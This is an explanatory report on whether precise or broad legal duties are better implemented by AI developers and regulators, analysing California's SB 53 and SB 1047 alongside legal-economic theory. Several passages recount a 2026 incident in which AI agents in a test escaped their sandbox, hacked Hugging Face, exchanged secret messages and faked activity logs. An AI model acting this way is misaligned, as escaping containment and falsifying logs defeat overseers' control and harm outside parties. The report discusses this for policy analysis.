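# How the specificity of legal duties affects whether AI developers and regulators implement them

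## What makes a legal duty specific, and what counts as implementing it

A legal duty is specific to the extent that its text settles in advance who must do what, by when, and how others will judge whether they did it. Two California texts on artificial intelligence differ widely in specificity. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of mass casualties and comparable harms.

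Ordinary negligence law requires reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable person or firm would take against foreseeable harm. Checking whether a company filed a report on time only requires comparing dates, but checking whether it took reasonable care requires first deciding what a reasonable company would have done. A court usually decides this after the event.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws modeled on SB 53, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so legislators will face this choice of wording again. The choice depends partly on which kind of duty government agencies and AI companies carry out more fully. Most people would guess the precise kind, and they may well be right, but we would see much of the same evidence even if they were wrong.

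The 15-day duty is close to what lawyers call a rule, a duty whose author settles most of its content before anyone acts. "Take reasonable care" is a broad duty, and a court or regulator supplies most of its content afterwards, case by case. (Legal writers call this a "standard", which is confusing here because the word also means a technical specification.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished law that gets its content before people act from law that gets it later. He treated the amount of detail in a law as a separate question, and did so again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). A speed limit, for instance, is set in advance but has very little detail. In this report, a duty is specific only if it is both detailed and settled in advance.

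A broad duty can also become more specific over time. Once courts have repeatedly held that a precaution is part of reasonable care, companies know in advance that it is required. Courts have had little chance to do this for catastrophic AI risk.

Rules and broad duties are therefore the ends of a scale. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on frontier AI from the research organisation GovAI, describes regulation in general as a spectrum on which the right level of specificity may differ between requirements and change over time. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) turns this idea into a score with five grades, from no safety standards to comprehensive ones with detailed technical requirements. A single grade is useful for comparing countries but less useful for predicting conduct, because a duty can be exact in one respect and almost entirely unspecified in another.

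### Five parts of specificity

*A Grammar of Institutions*, a 1995 political science paper by Crawford and Ostrom, splits legal statements into five components: whom the statement addresses, whether it commands or permits, the action, the conditions, and the sanction. The paper counts any command with a sanction as a "rule", including "take reasonable care or pay damages", but this report uses the word more narrowly. A slightly different list works better for studying implementation. Every duty is a command, so this report drops that component and adds one for how others check performance. The five parts are who is covered, what act the law requires, by when, how anyone measures fulfilment, and what follows a breach.

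| Part | Incident reports, SB 53 | Reasonable care, SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers of models above the same figure that also cost over $100 million to train |
| What act | Report a "critical safety incident" | Take "appropriate measures" against unreasonable risk |
| By when | 15 days from discovery, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Before training begins |
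| How measured | The state reviews the reports it receives | Yearly outside audit |
| What follows a breach | Civil penalty of up to $1 million | Lawsuit by the Attorney General |

The supposedly vague bill is vague mainly in one row of the table, since it had a numerical threshold, a point in time and an auditor. SB 53 has a tighter deadline but a looser check. Its exact number, 10^26, is a proxy for something harder to define. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure.

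SB 53 is weakest in the "what act" row, as a real case showed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the statutory definition required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. That left only the fourth kind, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

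They thought it arguable that deception had occurred, and also that the test fell outside the exclusion, since OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking skill, not deceit. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to show, because the monetary harm was limited and nobody was hurt. They concluded that it was unclear whether the duty applied. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, was firmer, telling a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An outside investigation published later that month found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but does little to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

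So the 15-day period, the most exact provision in the law, never started. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires people to know, before they report, facts that only a report and an inquiry would reveal.

### Implementation, compliance and outcome

A developer or regulator implements a legal duty when it changes what it does in order to carry out that duty. Publishing a document is not enough, but it can implement the duty without achieving the outcome, which is the result the law was meant to produce. Compliance is conduct that meets the legal test, whether or not the law caused it. SB 53 distinguishes implementation from compliance and publication unusually clearly, though people often use the terms loosely. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the document in which a company explains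 how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

A company can comply with a legal duty without implementing anything. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers were already voluntarily writing, using and publishing frontier AI frameworks. A developer whose existing framework covered the required topics met the publishing duty on the first day without doing anything new. A company can also implement a duty and still break the law, for example by building a detection system and training staff to use it but filing its first report on day 17, after the deadline.

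Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards against models acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research once a model reached high cybersecurity risk. In early 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. If this allegation, which is not a finding, is correct, OpenAI met its duty to publish the framework but not its duty to implement it, and anyone counting published frameworks would still have recorded a success.

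Complying with a duty also doesn't guarantee the outcome the law was meant to produce. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. If Snow read the definition correctly, then in the Hugging Face case OpenAI fully complied with the reporting duty, had nothing to implement, and the state's incident system produced no evidence. The public learned about the case from OpenAI's own disclosure and from investigators to whom the company gave limited access.

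### From legislature to agency to company

Many legal duties reach companies through an intermediate body that has duties of its own. A directive is an order from a legislature, a president or a court to a government agency. SB 53 contains several. One requires the Office of Emergency Services to open a channel for incident reports but sets no date. Another requires the office to produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting January 1, 2027. That date is a statutory deadline, meaning a date in a law by which an agency must act. Developers' duty to report within 15 days therefore depended on a directive with no deadline. If the office had been slow to open the channel, developers would have had a precise duty but no settled way to perform it.

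A legal duty can also become more or less specific when an agency turns a directive into rules for companies. Suppose a legislature orders an agency to regulate AI developers by March 1, and the agency meets that specific deadline with a broad regulation that obliges them to "manage risks appropriately". Under the US Clean Air Act, by contrast, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards that protect public health, and the agency wrote limits in parts per million. Evidence that agencies obey specific directives therefore doesn't show what companies do. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that on September 18, 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. How exact the companies' duties become will depend on how those regulations are drafted.

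SB 53 adds a step, because it requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks instead of prescribing the measures. This approach is called management-based regulation. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise in that document works much like a rule, and a company that writes vaguely gives itself a lighter duty. SB 1047 would have addressed this by requiring each developer's safety protocol to be detailed enough for a third party to check. Singer and colleagues list how detailed SB 53 frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

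### Why specific duties may look better than they are

If a study sorted legal duties by how specific their wording is, it might find that the people and organizations bound by them carried out the specific ones more often. Specificity may be the cause, but two other explanations fit that finding equally well.

Selection is one problem, because lawmakers write specific duties where the task is easy or everyone agrees, and general ones where it is hard or contested. The ten duties below are invented.

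| Invented duty | Wording | Task | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the safety framework online by January 1 | Specific | Easy | Yes |
| File an incident form within 15 days | Specific | Easy | Yes |
| Name a contact person by March 1 | Specific | Easy | Yes |
| State each model's release date at launch | Specific | Easy | Yes |
| Cut successful misuse attempts to 1 in 10,000 by July 1 | Specific | Hard | No |
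| Give staff suitable notice of their rights | Broad | Easy | Yes |
| Keep model weights adequately secure | Broad | Hard | No |
| Maintain effective human oversight | Broad | Hard | No |
| Weigh risks properly before internal use | Broad | Hard | No |
| Take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse | Broad | Hard | No |

Addressees carried out four of the five specific duties and one of the five broad ones. The difference came from the difficulty of the tasks, and wording had no effect. Addressees did every easy task, including the one in broad language, and no hard task, including the one with a number and a date. A reader who looks only at the second and fourth columns would wrongly conclude that wording had a large effect.

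SB 53 went through this kind of selection. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, legislators responded to opposition by dropping a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation who counts as a developer. The provisions that remained were partly those that opponents minded least, so if companies implement SB 53 well, the narrowing will be part of the reason. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, as when a legislature sets a tight deadline because an agency has been slow to act.

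The other explanation is the measurement problem, that outsiders can check specific duties more easily. If those responsible had carried out all ten duties in the table, an auditor could confirm the posted framework, the filed form and, given the test data, the misuse rate. She would have a much harder time confirming "effective" oversight, and if she counted only what she could confirm, the broad duties would again appear unimplemented. Compliance with precisely worded duties can also be hard to see, though. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

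Enforcement also affects whether companies implement a duty, and people can easily mistake its effects for those of specificity. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that the act has no systematic means of verification and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Making the duties more specific would not change this. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that begin to fill this gap. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors. These laws could change how companies behave under SB 53 without changing the duties it imposes.

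A determined official can also enforce a broad law. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and foreseeability is a concept used in judging reasonable care. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant and that no court has ruled. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. By October, before Bonta sued, the company was saying that it had strengthened safeguards across its research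 systems. Bad publicity, the state's investigation or alarm at the hack could each explain that, but the 15-day rule could not if Snow was right that it never applied.

Enforcement is also hard to separate from specificity. *From Principles to Rules* notes that specific rules are easier to enforce, though they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. If precise wording makes prosecution easier, and companies behave better because they expect prosecution, enforcement is part of how specificity works and a study should not control for it. A study should control for enforcement if legislators merely tend to attach heavier penalties to precise duties.

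### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models of precision can show which conditions should matter, but not how large any effect is. Statistical studies of how agencies respond to court decisions cover many orders at once, but judges choose how specific to be, which introduces selection bias. In histories of statutes that moved from general to specific orders, the agency and the subject stay roughly constant, but money, politics and public attention change. Audits of AI directives to US agencies record which tasks officials finished, but they tend to favour tasks that an auditor can easily mark as complete.

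Experiments can randomly assign the wording of a duty, which removes selection, but they usually involve small stakes and participants who do not run AI companies. Comparisons between industries involve real firms and real money but lack random assignment. The texts of AI safety laws establish what the duties are, but not how companies behave. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence but also the most limited, because there are only a handful of firms, SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, and only the firms can supply many of the facts. Studies of firms' resources and incentives can explain why two companies behave differently under identical wording, but not how either would have behaved under different wording.

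## What theory predicts about precise and broad duties

### Writing costs and application costs

Working out what a legal duty requires costs money. For a rule, officials pay most of it once, when they commission studies, hear objections and settle on a number or a procedure. For a broad duty, each company pays when it decides how to behave, and the parties and the court pay again if there is a dispute. Kaplow built his 1992 analysis on this difference. Rules usually cost more to write but less to interpret and judge, so the cheaper choice depends largely on how often people will need to know what the duty requires.

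Suppose an agency wants developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. A rule with a full test procedure would cost $10 million to write, and each application would cost companies and officials a combined $0.1 million. A broad duty to test "adequately" would cost $2 million to write and $0.5 million per application. The rule would cost $8 million more to write but save $0.4 million per application, so it would be cheaper overall if applied more than 20 times.

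An application here is any occasion on which somebody has to find out what the law requires, including the many that never reach a court. A speed limit reaches its twentieth application within seconds, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers. If five companies each release two major models a year, there are ten applications a year and the rule takes two years to pay for itself, which is a long time for a technical rule about AI to stay correct. If the agency has to rewrite the rule every year at full price, it costs $11 million a year, while the broad duty costs $7 million in its first year and $5 million in each later one. If the rule stays correct for five years, it costs $15 million in all and the broad duty costs $27 million. With so few firms, which option is cheaper depends almost entirely on how fast the rule goes out of date.

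Few firms also means few disputes, so the court rulings that would make a broad duty more specific, and cheaper to apply, come late.

Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires than when a court will decide that afterwards. A landlord who would have to pay a lawyer $3,000 to learn what "adequate" heating means may guess, whereas a company that spends billions on training models will buy the advice. On this reasoning, precision should matter a great deal for small firms and much less for frontier developers, except on questions that no lawyer could answer at any price, which may well include questions about catastrophic AI risk.

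The comparison also assumes that a regulator can learn what precautions cost. If only the developer knows what a safeguard costs, it can exaggerate the figure when a court applies a broad duty and decides what was reasonable. A precise rule prevents this, but the developer can still exaggerate while the agency is drafting the rule.

### Diver's three tests of a precise rule

A rule can be easy to apply and still lead people to do the wrong thing. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) distinguishes three qualities that lawyers tend to conflate when they call a rule precise. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings shared by everyone it addresses, accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort, and congruent if it produces the conduct its author wanted.

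As an example, Diver compared three ways of writing a law on when airline pilots must retire. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the risk of accidents outweighs the cost of training a replacement. The first version, which was the actual US rule, bars anyone from piloting a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday. It is transparent, but it grounds safe pilots of 61 and lets some dangerous pilots of 55 keep flying. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". This seems to match the policymaker's aim, but two examiners could interpret it very differently. The third uses tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The tables are objective and might sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

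Diver also tried to avoid these trade-offs and could not. If the age limit has an exception for robust sixty-year-olds, somebody must define robust. "Reasonably healthy" is opaque, while a weightlifting and running test is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors such as age, alertness and experience to the unreasonable-risk version helps little unless somebody says how much each factor weighs. Drafters of AI laws who attach lists of considerations to a broad duty face the same problem.

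Compute thresholds resemble the pilots' age limit in that a number like 10^26 operations will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. *From Principles to Rules* treats these thresholds only as a first filter that decides who must carry out a fuller risk assessment. Lawmakers can amend a threshold, but Diver noted that amendment is costly and that society bears the errors in the meantime. The pilots' age limit dated from 1959, and Congress did not raise it to 65 until 2007.

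Both precise and broad duties can cover too much or too little. A broad duty can match its aim as written but miss it in practice because people misread it. Making a duty more precise shifts mistakes from the people who apply the law to the people who write it.

Diver predicted that precision raises compliance at first, because people can easily tell whether the law covers what they plan to do and because easy enforcement makes evasion pointless. Beyond some point, further detail lowers compliance, because the right provision becomes hard to find and apply. He thought precision was most valuable where people can easily conceal a breach, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals or overfishing, and where officials must settle large numbers of cases. He favoured flexible or intricate wording where the same act does very different amounts of harm in different places, as when factories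 discharge the same pollutant into different streams.

A frontier AI developer can easily hide what it does with a model inside the company before release, which favors precise duties. But there are few cases, and models differ a good deal in how dangerous they are, which favors flexible ones.

Diver expected instructions to an agency's own enforcement staff to be vaguer than rules for the public, because staff share a training and work under continuous supervision. That reasoning does not apply to a legislature's directives to an agency, because the legislature does not supervise the agency day by day and the agency may have different goals. Exact wording is one way to make up for the missing supervision.

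Diver based the article partly on a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference had urged a series of agencies, including the securities regulator and the parole commission, to state their policies more precisely. Diver was more cautious, concluding that generalisations about the best degree of precision are "inherently suspect", but he proposed a way to measure it. Researchers would ask a sample of the people a rule addresses to apply it to invented cases. Agreement among the respondents would measure transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He considered these only expensive proxies, but the exercise would suit AI statutes well, since a few dozen company lawyers make up most of the audience.

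### How uncertainty produces too much care or too little

Kaplow and Diver both expect people to follow a clear law more closely, at least up to a point. Economists who modelled how a company responds to an unclear law found that it may take too little care or too much. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), gives an accessible account of this result.

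Let x stand for how risky a company's conduct is, B(x) for what the company gains from it and L(x) for the harm it can expect to cause others. The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. The company does not know where a court will draw the line. It knows only F(x), the chance that a court will find conduct x illegal and make it pay for the whole harm. It therefore maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x). At x*, the effect on the company of taking slightly more risk is

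[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

where the marks denote rates of change. The first part is the temptation to be careless: since the company may escape liability, it can ignore part of any extra harm. The second part works the other way. Each bit of extra caution lowers the chance of having to pay for anything at all, and when the harm is large that is worth a lot. If the first part is bigger the company takes too little care, and if the second is bigger it takes too much.

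An invented example shows both. A developer can spend $10 million, $20 million or $30 million on safeguards. Its total cost is that spending plus the expected harm multiplied by the chance that a court holds it liable. If courts are fairly predictable, that chance is 90% at $10 million, 50% at $20 million and 10% at $30 million. If courts are erratic, the chances are 55%, 50% and 45%.

| Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's bill, fairly predictable courts | Developer's bill, erratic courts |
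|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 52 | 47.8 | 33.1 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 24 | 54 | 32.4 | 40.8 |

Society does best if the developer spends 20 on care. If the law said plainly that 20 is enough, the developer would spend exactly that and owe nothing. With fairly predictable courts it spends 30, because the extra 10 makes liability unlikely. With erratic courts it spends 10, because spending more would hardly change its chance of being held liable. The courts' errors are symmetrical around the right answer in both cases, but their effects on spending don't cancel out. Roughly, mild uncertainty about the legal test makes companies too careful, and severe uncertainty makes them not careful enough.

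The result depends on what a company pays when it loses. If courts charge only for the harm beyond what a careful company would have caused, companies have no reason to be overcautious, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care. A small fixed fine is even worse. If a fine of 1, the maximum penalty for a breach of SB 53 in these units, replaces the damages in the example, the developer spends 10 whether the courts are predictable, erratic or perfectly clear. So making a duty more precise could have no effect if the penalty is too small. The example leaves out reputation and lawsuits under other laws, which may matter more to a real company than the fine.

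The results in the column with predictable courts can mislead anyone comparing kinds of duty. A developer that spends 30 has done more than the law's authors wanted, but a researcher would record it as a model of implementation. A mildly vague duty backed by heavy damages could therefore appear to work better than an exact one. It would produce more care, but the extra care would cost more than it is worth.

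*Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, seeks a simpler answer. It replaces the search for the ideal level of care with something closer to legal practice, a company's choice of how strong a legal position to take. Under this approach, companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. The market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and a regulator can respond by clarifying the law or even by repeating that it is still unclear.

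Large companies seem to dislike legal uncertainty however it affects their conduct. Baker and Raskolnikov explain why in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. When the law becomes vaguer, a company that has already chosen its best level of care gains almost nothing by adjusting it slightly, but it bears all the added risk that a regulator will disapprove. Big, well-advised firms may therefore prefer a clear rule to a vague one even if the clear rule is less favourable to them. An AI company's lobbying for clarity is thus weak evidence that it expects the clear rule to be lax.

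### Why judges and legislators choose vague words

Research had already found that officials are less likely to implement vague rulings than clear ones. Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, argued that judges can have good reasons to be vague despite that risk. Some vagueness comes from the natural imprecision of language, but their explanation centres on political calculation.

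One reason judges issue broad orders is that they lack expertise. A judge may be sure that conditions in a prison are unlawful without knowing which changes would fix them. A broad order leaves the choice to officials who know the prison, much as a legislature leaves details to an agency.

The other reason for vagueness is the prospect of defiance. If a court orders a city to move 200 prisoners by June 1 and the city does nothing, everybody can see on June 2 that the city has ignored the court, and the next official will find it easier to do the same. If the court orders the city to "improve conditions", there is no date on which defiance becomes obvious, which protects the court's standing. But vagueness also deprives the court of its best means of pressure, since the public can't hold the city to an unclear obligation. Judges have to weigh these two effects, and a court that expects the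 public to take its side may do better to be exact.

The selection problem could arise because judges save their clear orders for officials who were going to obey anyway. The usual theory of why legislatures delegate predicts the opposite pattern, in which a legislature leaves less discretion to an agency it distrusts.

Diver described a further reason for legislators to be vague. The more people must agree on a text and the more their values differ, the more attractive it becomes to use a phrase that each can read in their own way. Of judges' two motives for vagueness, not knowing the right answer applies easily to AI legislation. Fear of open defiance applies less well, because a state does not depend on its reputation for being obeyed in quite the way a court does.

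### Black's paradoxes of principles-based regulation

In financial regulation, a broad duty is usually called a "principle". Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), which informed GovAI's work on AI, came out when Britain's Financial Services Authority was building its supervision of banks around eleven broad principles. Black described seven paradoxes in this approach, and several of them concern whether firms carry out what a principle requires.

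A principle can be worded generally and still be quite precise in use if the regulator and the firms share an understanding of it. Bankers who have dealt with the same supervisors for twenty years may know exactly what "treat customers fairly" excludes, while a newcomer would not. Principles are also supposed to let firms choose how to comply, but this freedom can make firms more cautious and more alike, because each copies whatever the regulator is known to have accepted. The developer in the numerical example is similarly overcautious, but here the cause is imitation.

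Enforcement is harder to get right. Firms will not take a principle seriously if the regulator never punishes breaches. If the regulator punishes too readily, firms ask for detailed guidance to protect themselves, and enough guidance turns the principle into a set of detailed rules. Principles are also meant to build trust between regulator and firm, but they work well only where trust already exists. Black's other paradoxes concern communication between regulator and firm, the strain on firms' internal controls, and ethics, where principles may encourage firms to think about right and wrong or may let them act less scrupulously.

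In 2009, during the financial crisis, Hector Sants, who ran the Financial Services Authority, said that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules*, which Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and three co-authors first released in 2024 and revised in August 2025, applies this literature to frontier AI. It recommends that policymakers decide, separately for each safety requirement, how specific it should be at most and who should specify it. The second question matters because an agency, a standards body or the developer itself will have to supply any detail that a legislature leaves out, as developers do when they write the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

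Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices:

- scaling up capabilities responsibly, which means setting in advance the conditions for building or releasing a more capable model
- testing models for dangerous abilities, including by simulated attack
- reporting on models and sharing information
- security, especially protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)
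- a channel for reporting vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- control and audit of training data

One level of detail would not fit all nine. A law could already specify almost everything about a vulnerability channel, including who may use it, where the company must publish it, and how many days the company has to reply. Nobody yet knows which misuse monitoring methods will stop a determined abuser, so a detailed rule on monitoring would mostly be a guess. Testing falls in between, because a legislature can specify when a developer must test a model, but the tests themselves may be obsolete in a year. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a specific rule requiring developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of a model's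 answers. Such a law would hold every developer to that technique even after better ones appeared.

They recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles for safe development and deployment, and write some requirements as rules from the outset. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their capacity to regulate. They think the law should probably become more rule-based over time. In Kaplow's terms, the broad duty applies until a good rule costs less to write and will last longer. The oversight also responds to Black, since a principle has little force if nobody supervises it and each company judges its own conduct.

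The advice rests on seven assumptions, which they labelled A to G:

- A: the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly
- B: many safety practices are immature
- C: developers are best placed to invent better ones
- D: developers' incentives do not match the public interest
- E: regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information
- F: regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at setting detailed rules
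- G: developers can handle regulatory uncertainty

Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they concede, may have reason to prefer more rules.

### The assumptions after the events of 2026

The events of 2026 fit A and B. California set its definition of a critical safety incident in September 2025, and the Hugging Face hack ten months later probably fell outside it. This may be because legislators didn't know how AI would misbehave. It may also be because bargaining over SB 53 produced a narrow law, in which case the gap would tell us little about A. The evidence for B is more direct, because the hack began inside a test, and testing is one of the nine practices. California was also still creating a register of AI auditors in September 2026, which suggests the auditing profession is young.

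The legislature found that major developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them to, which supports C. But a developer that is best placed to improve safety may not want to pay for it, which is the subject of D. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex would strongly support D if proven. OpenAI's disclosure of the hack is weak evidence against D, since a company may disclose early because it expects the story to come out.

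E and F are in tension because an official who knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to judge a company's safety plan. Bauer-Kahan's doubts about compliance with SB 53 suggest that E is right. F can still be right too, since people can sometimes judge work they could not have produced, as an examiner does when marking an answer. But the official would need to see the company's full plan, and a published framework shows only what the company chose to include.

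F went untested in California in 2026, because SB 53 does not require any agency to decide whether a framework is adequate. The law looks much like the first recommendation without the second. The audit laws that Newsom signed in September move towards the second, and his order that agencies draft safety regulations could lead either to closer oversight or straight to detailed rules. If those agencies write good detailed rules quickly, F will look weaker than it does now.

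G holds for the large developers that bear the heaviest duties under SB 53, since they can tolerate some legal uncertainty. Although Bonta's lawsuit rests on two very broad laws, OpenAI has publicly complained about unequal treatment, not about being unable to cope. Baker and Raskolnikov's argument still applies, since coping with uncertainty costs even rich companies money. Uncertainty would be harder on a small company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, so G is doubtful there.

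Overall, the year's evidence supports Schuett and colleagues' account of the problem (claims A, B and E) more than it supports their remedy. The remedy depends on claim F, which is still a plausible guess about what officials can do.

### Predictions that evidence could test

If Kaplow is right, companies will carry out rules more fully than broad duties, with the greatest difference among small firms that can't afford much advice. An equally wide gap among rich firms would weaken his explanation but not the case for precision. Diver would expect the benefit to shrink and then reverse as provisions multiply, so a study that compared only "vague" with "specific" duties could miss the point where it reverses.

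Calfee and Craswell's model predicts that a somewhat vague duty leads to more spending on safety than a clear rule when damages are heavy and courts are fairly predictable. Researchers can test this only by measuring how much care developers take. Counts of filed reports and met deadlines would miss the effect, because they record a developer that complies exactly and one that goes far beyond the requirement in the same way.

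Schuett and colleagues' argument implies that, while safety practices are immature, principles backed by close supervision should work better than either rules or unsupervised principles. Black's work implies that the result will also depend on the relationship between regulator and firms, so the same wording could succeed in one country and fail in another. Testing these predictions would require comparing several jurisdictions that chose differently between rules and principles at about the same time, and measuring how much supervision actually took place in each.

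The theories conflict on whether duties for frontier AI should be precise or broad. Kaplow's analysis favours broad duties because there are few firms and rules soon go out of date. Diver's point about breaches that are easy to conceal favours precise ones. A legislature could address both concerns by setting precise requirements for what officials need to monitor companies, such as reports, records and dates, and broad duties for the safeguards themselves. None of these theories guarantees that companies would carry out the broad duties.

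Staton and Vanberg's argument affects how to interpret the results of all such tests. If judges are clear where they expect obedience, court records will exaggerate the effect of clear wording. Comparisons of statutes will understate it if legislatures are strict with agencies they distrust. This account would fit well with a large effect in court records, a small one in statutes, and one in between in experiments, which avoid both distortions.

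## Statistical studies of agencies' responses to court decisions

When a US court finds that a federal agency has acted unlawfully, it reverses the agency's decision or remands it (sends the matter back for the agency to decide again), and rarely writes the new policy itself. Some rulings tell the agency almost exactly what to do next, while others only identify the mistake. Researchers can therefore compare many instructions that differ in how specific they are but come from the same court and go to the same kind of body, which is hard to do with statutes.

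### Spriggs on the US Supreme Court

Spriggs (1996), in *The Supreme Court and Federal Administrative Agencies*, studied how much federal agencies changed their policies after every Supreme Court opinion from the 1953 to 1990 terms that reversed or remanded an agency's decision. He assumed that agencies act strategically, weighing the drawbacks of changing a policy against those of keeping it, and that keeping it has greater drawbacks when circumstances favour the Court.

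Spriggs tested features of the opinion (how specific a change it ordered, its legal basis, whether it remanded the case, whether justices dissented), features of the agency, and outside pressure from litigants, interest groups, Congress and presidents. Specificity influenced how much policy changed, as did the agency's policy preferences, its age, and support from amici curiae (outsiders who file briefs in a case). He did not report Congress or presidents as influences.

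He used ordered probit, which suits outcomes that have a ranking but no natural unit. For example, a researcher might sort agencies' responses into no change, minor change and major change. Scoring these 0, 1 and 2 and averaging them would be misleading, because the step from none to minor may not be as large as the step from minor to major. Ordered probit instead assumes that each case has a hidden score for the pressure to change, which is a weighted sum of the measured influences plus a random part that follows the bell curve. The agency changes nothing if the score is below one cut-off, makes a major change if it is above a higher one, and makes a minor change if it is in between. The method finds the weights and cut-offs that best fit what the agencies did.

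In an invented example, the cut-offs between no change, minor change and major change are 0 and 1, and a vague opinion produces an average score of 0.2. The model then predicts no change in 42% of cases, a minor change in 37% and a major change in 21%. If specific wording adds 0.8 to the score, the figures become 16%, 34% and 50%. But if other pressures have already raised the average score to 2, the same 0.8 only raises the chance of a major change from 84% to 96%. The effect of specificity therefore depends on how much other pressure the agency is under, so a single figure for it describes only one kind of case. Spriggs's abstract reports that specificity mattered but doesn't give the size of the effect.

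The difficulty of the task is absent from the influences he listed, so the selection problem could explain some of his result.

The cases Spriggs studied are also unusual because the agency lost them. Kilwein and Brisbin (1996), in *Supreme Court Review of Federal Administrative Agencies*, found that from 1953 to 1991 the Court rarely reviewed agencies' actions and usually supported the agencies when it did.

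### Agencies that comply and change little

A year later, *Explaining Federal Bureaucratic Compliance with Supreme Court Opinions* (Spriggs, 1997) examined compliance instead of the amount of change. It found that agencies generally complied, though they sometimes responded in self-interested ways. The nature of the opinion, the character of the agency and the support of interest groups again helped explain which agencies complied. Spriggs thought agencies did not openly defy the Court mostly because they and the Court depend on each other.

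The two results mean that agencies can nearly always obey the Court and still vary a great deal in how much they change their policies. Many rulings only require an agency to reconsider a decision. In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should have considered costs before deciding that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) describes how the EPA complied without changing its policy. The agency considered costs, using data it had already gathered, and reached the same conclusion in early 2016.

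A more specific opinion leaves an agency fewer ways to do this. If the Court had told the EPA to withdraw the rule, the agency couldn't have complied while keeping it. Because a vague order is easy to satisfy, specificity should affect how much an agency changes more than whether it complies. Spriggs's summaries fit this reading, although he also found that the content of legal rules affects compliance.

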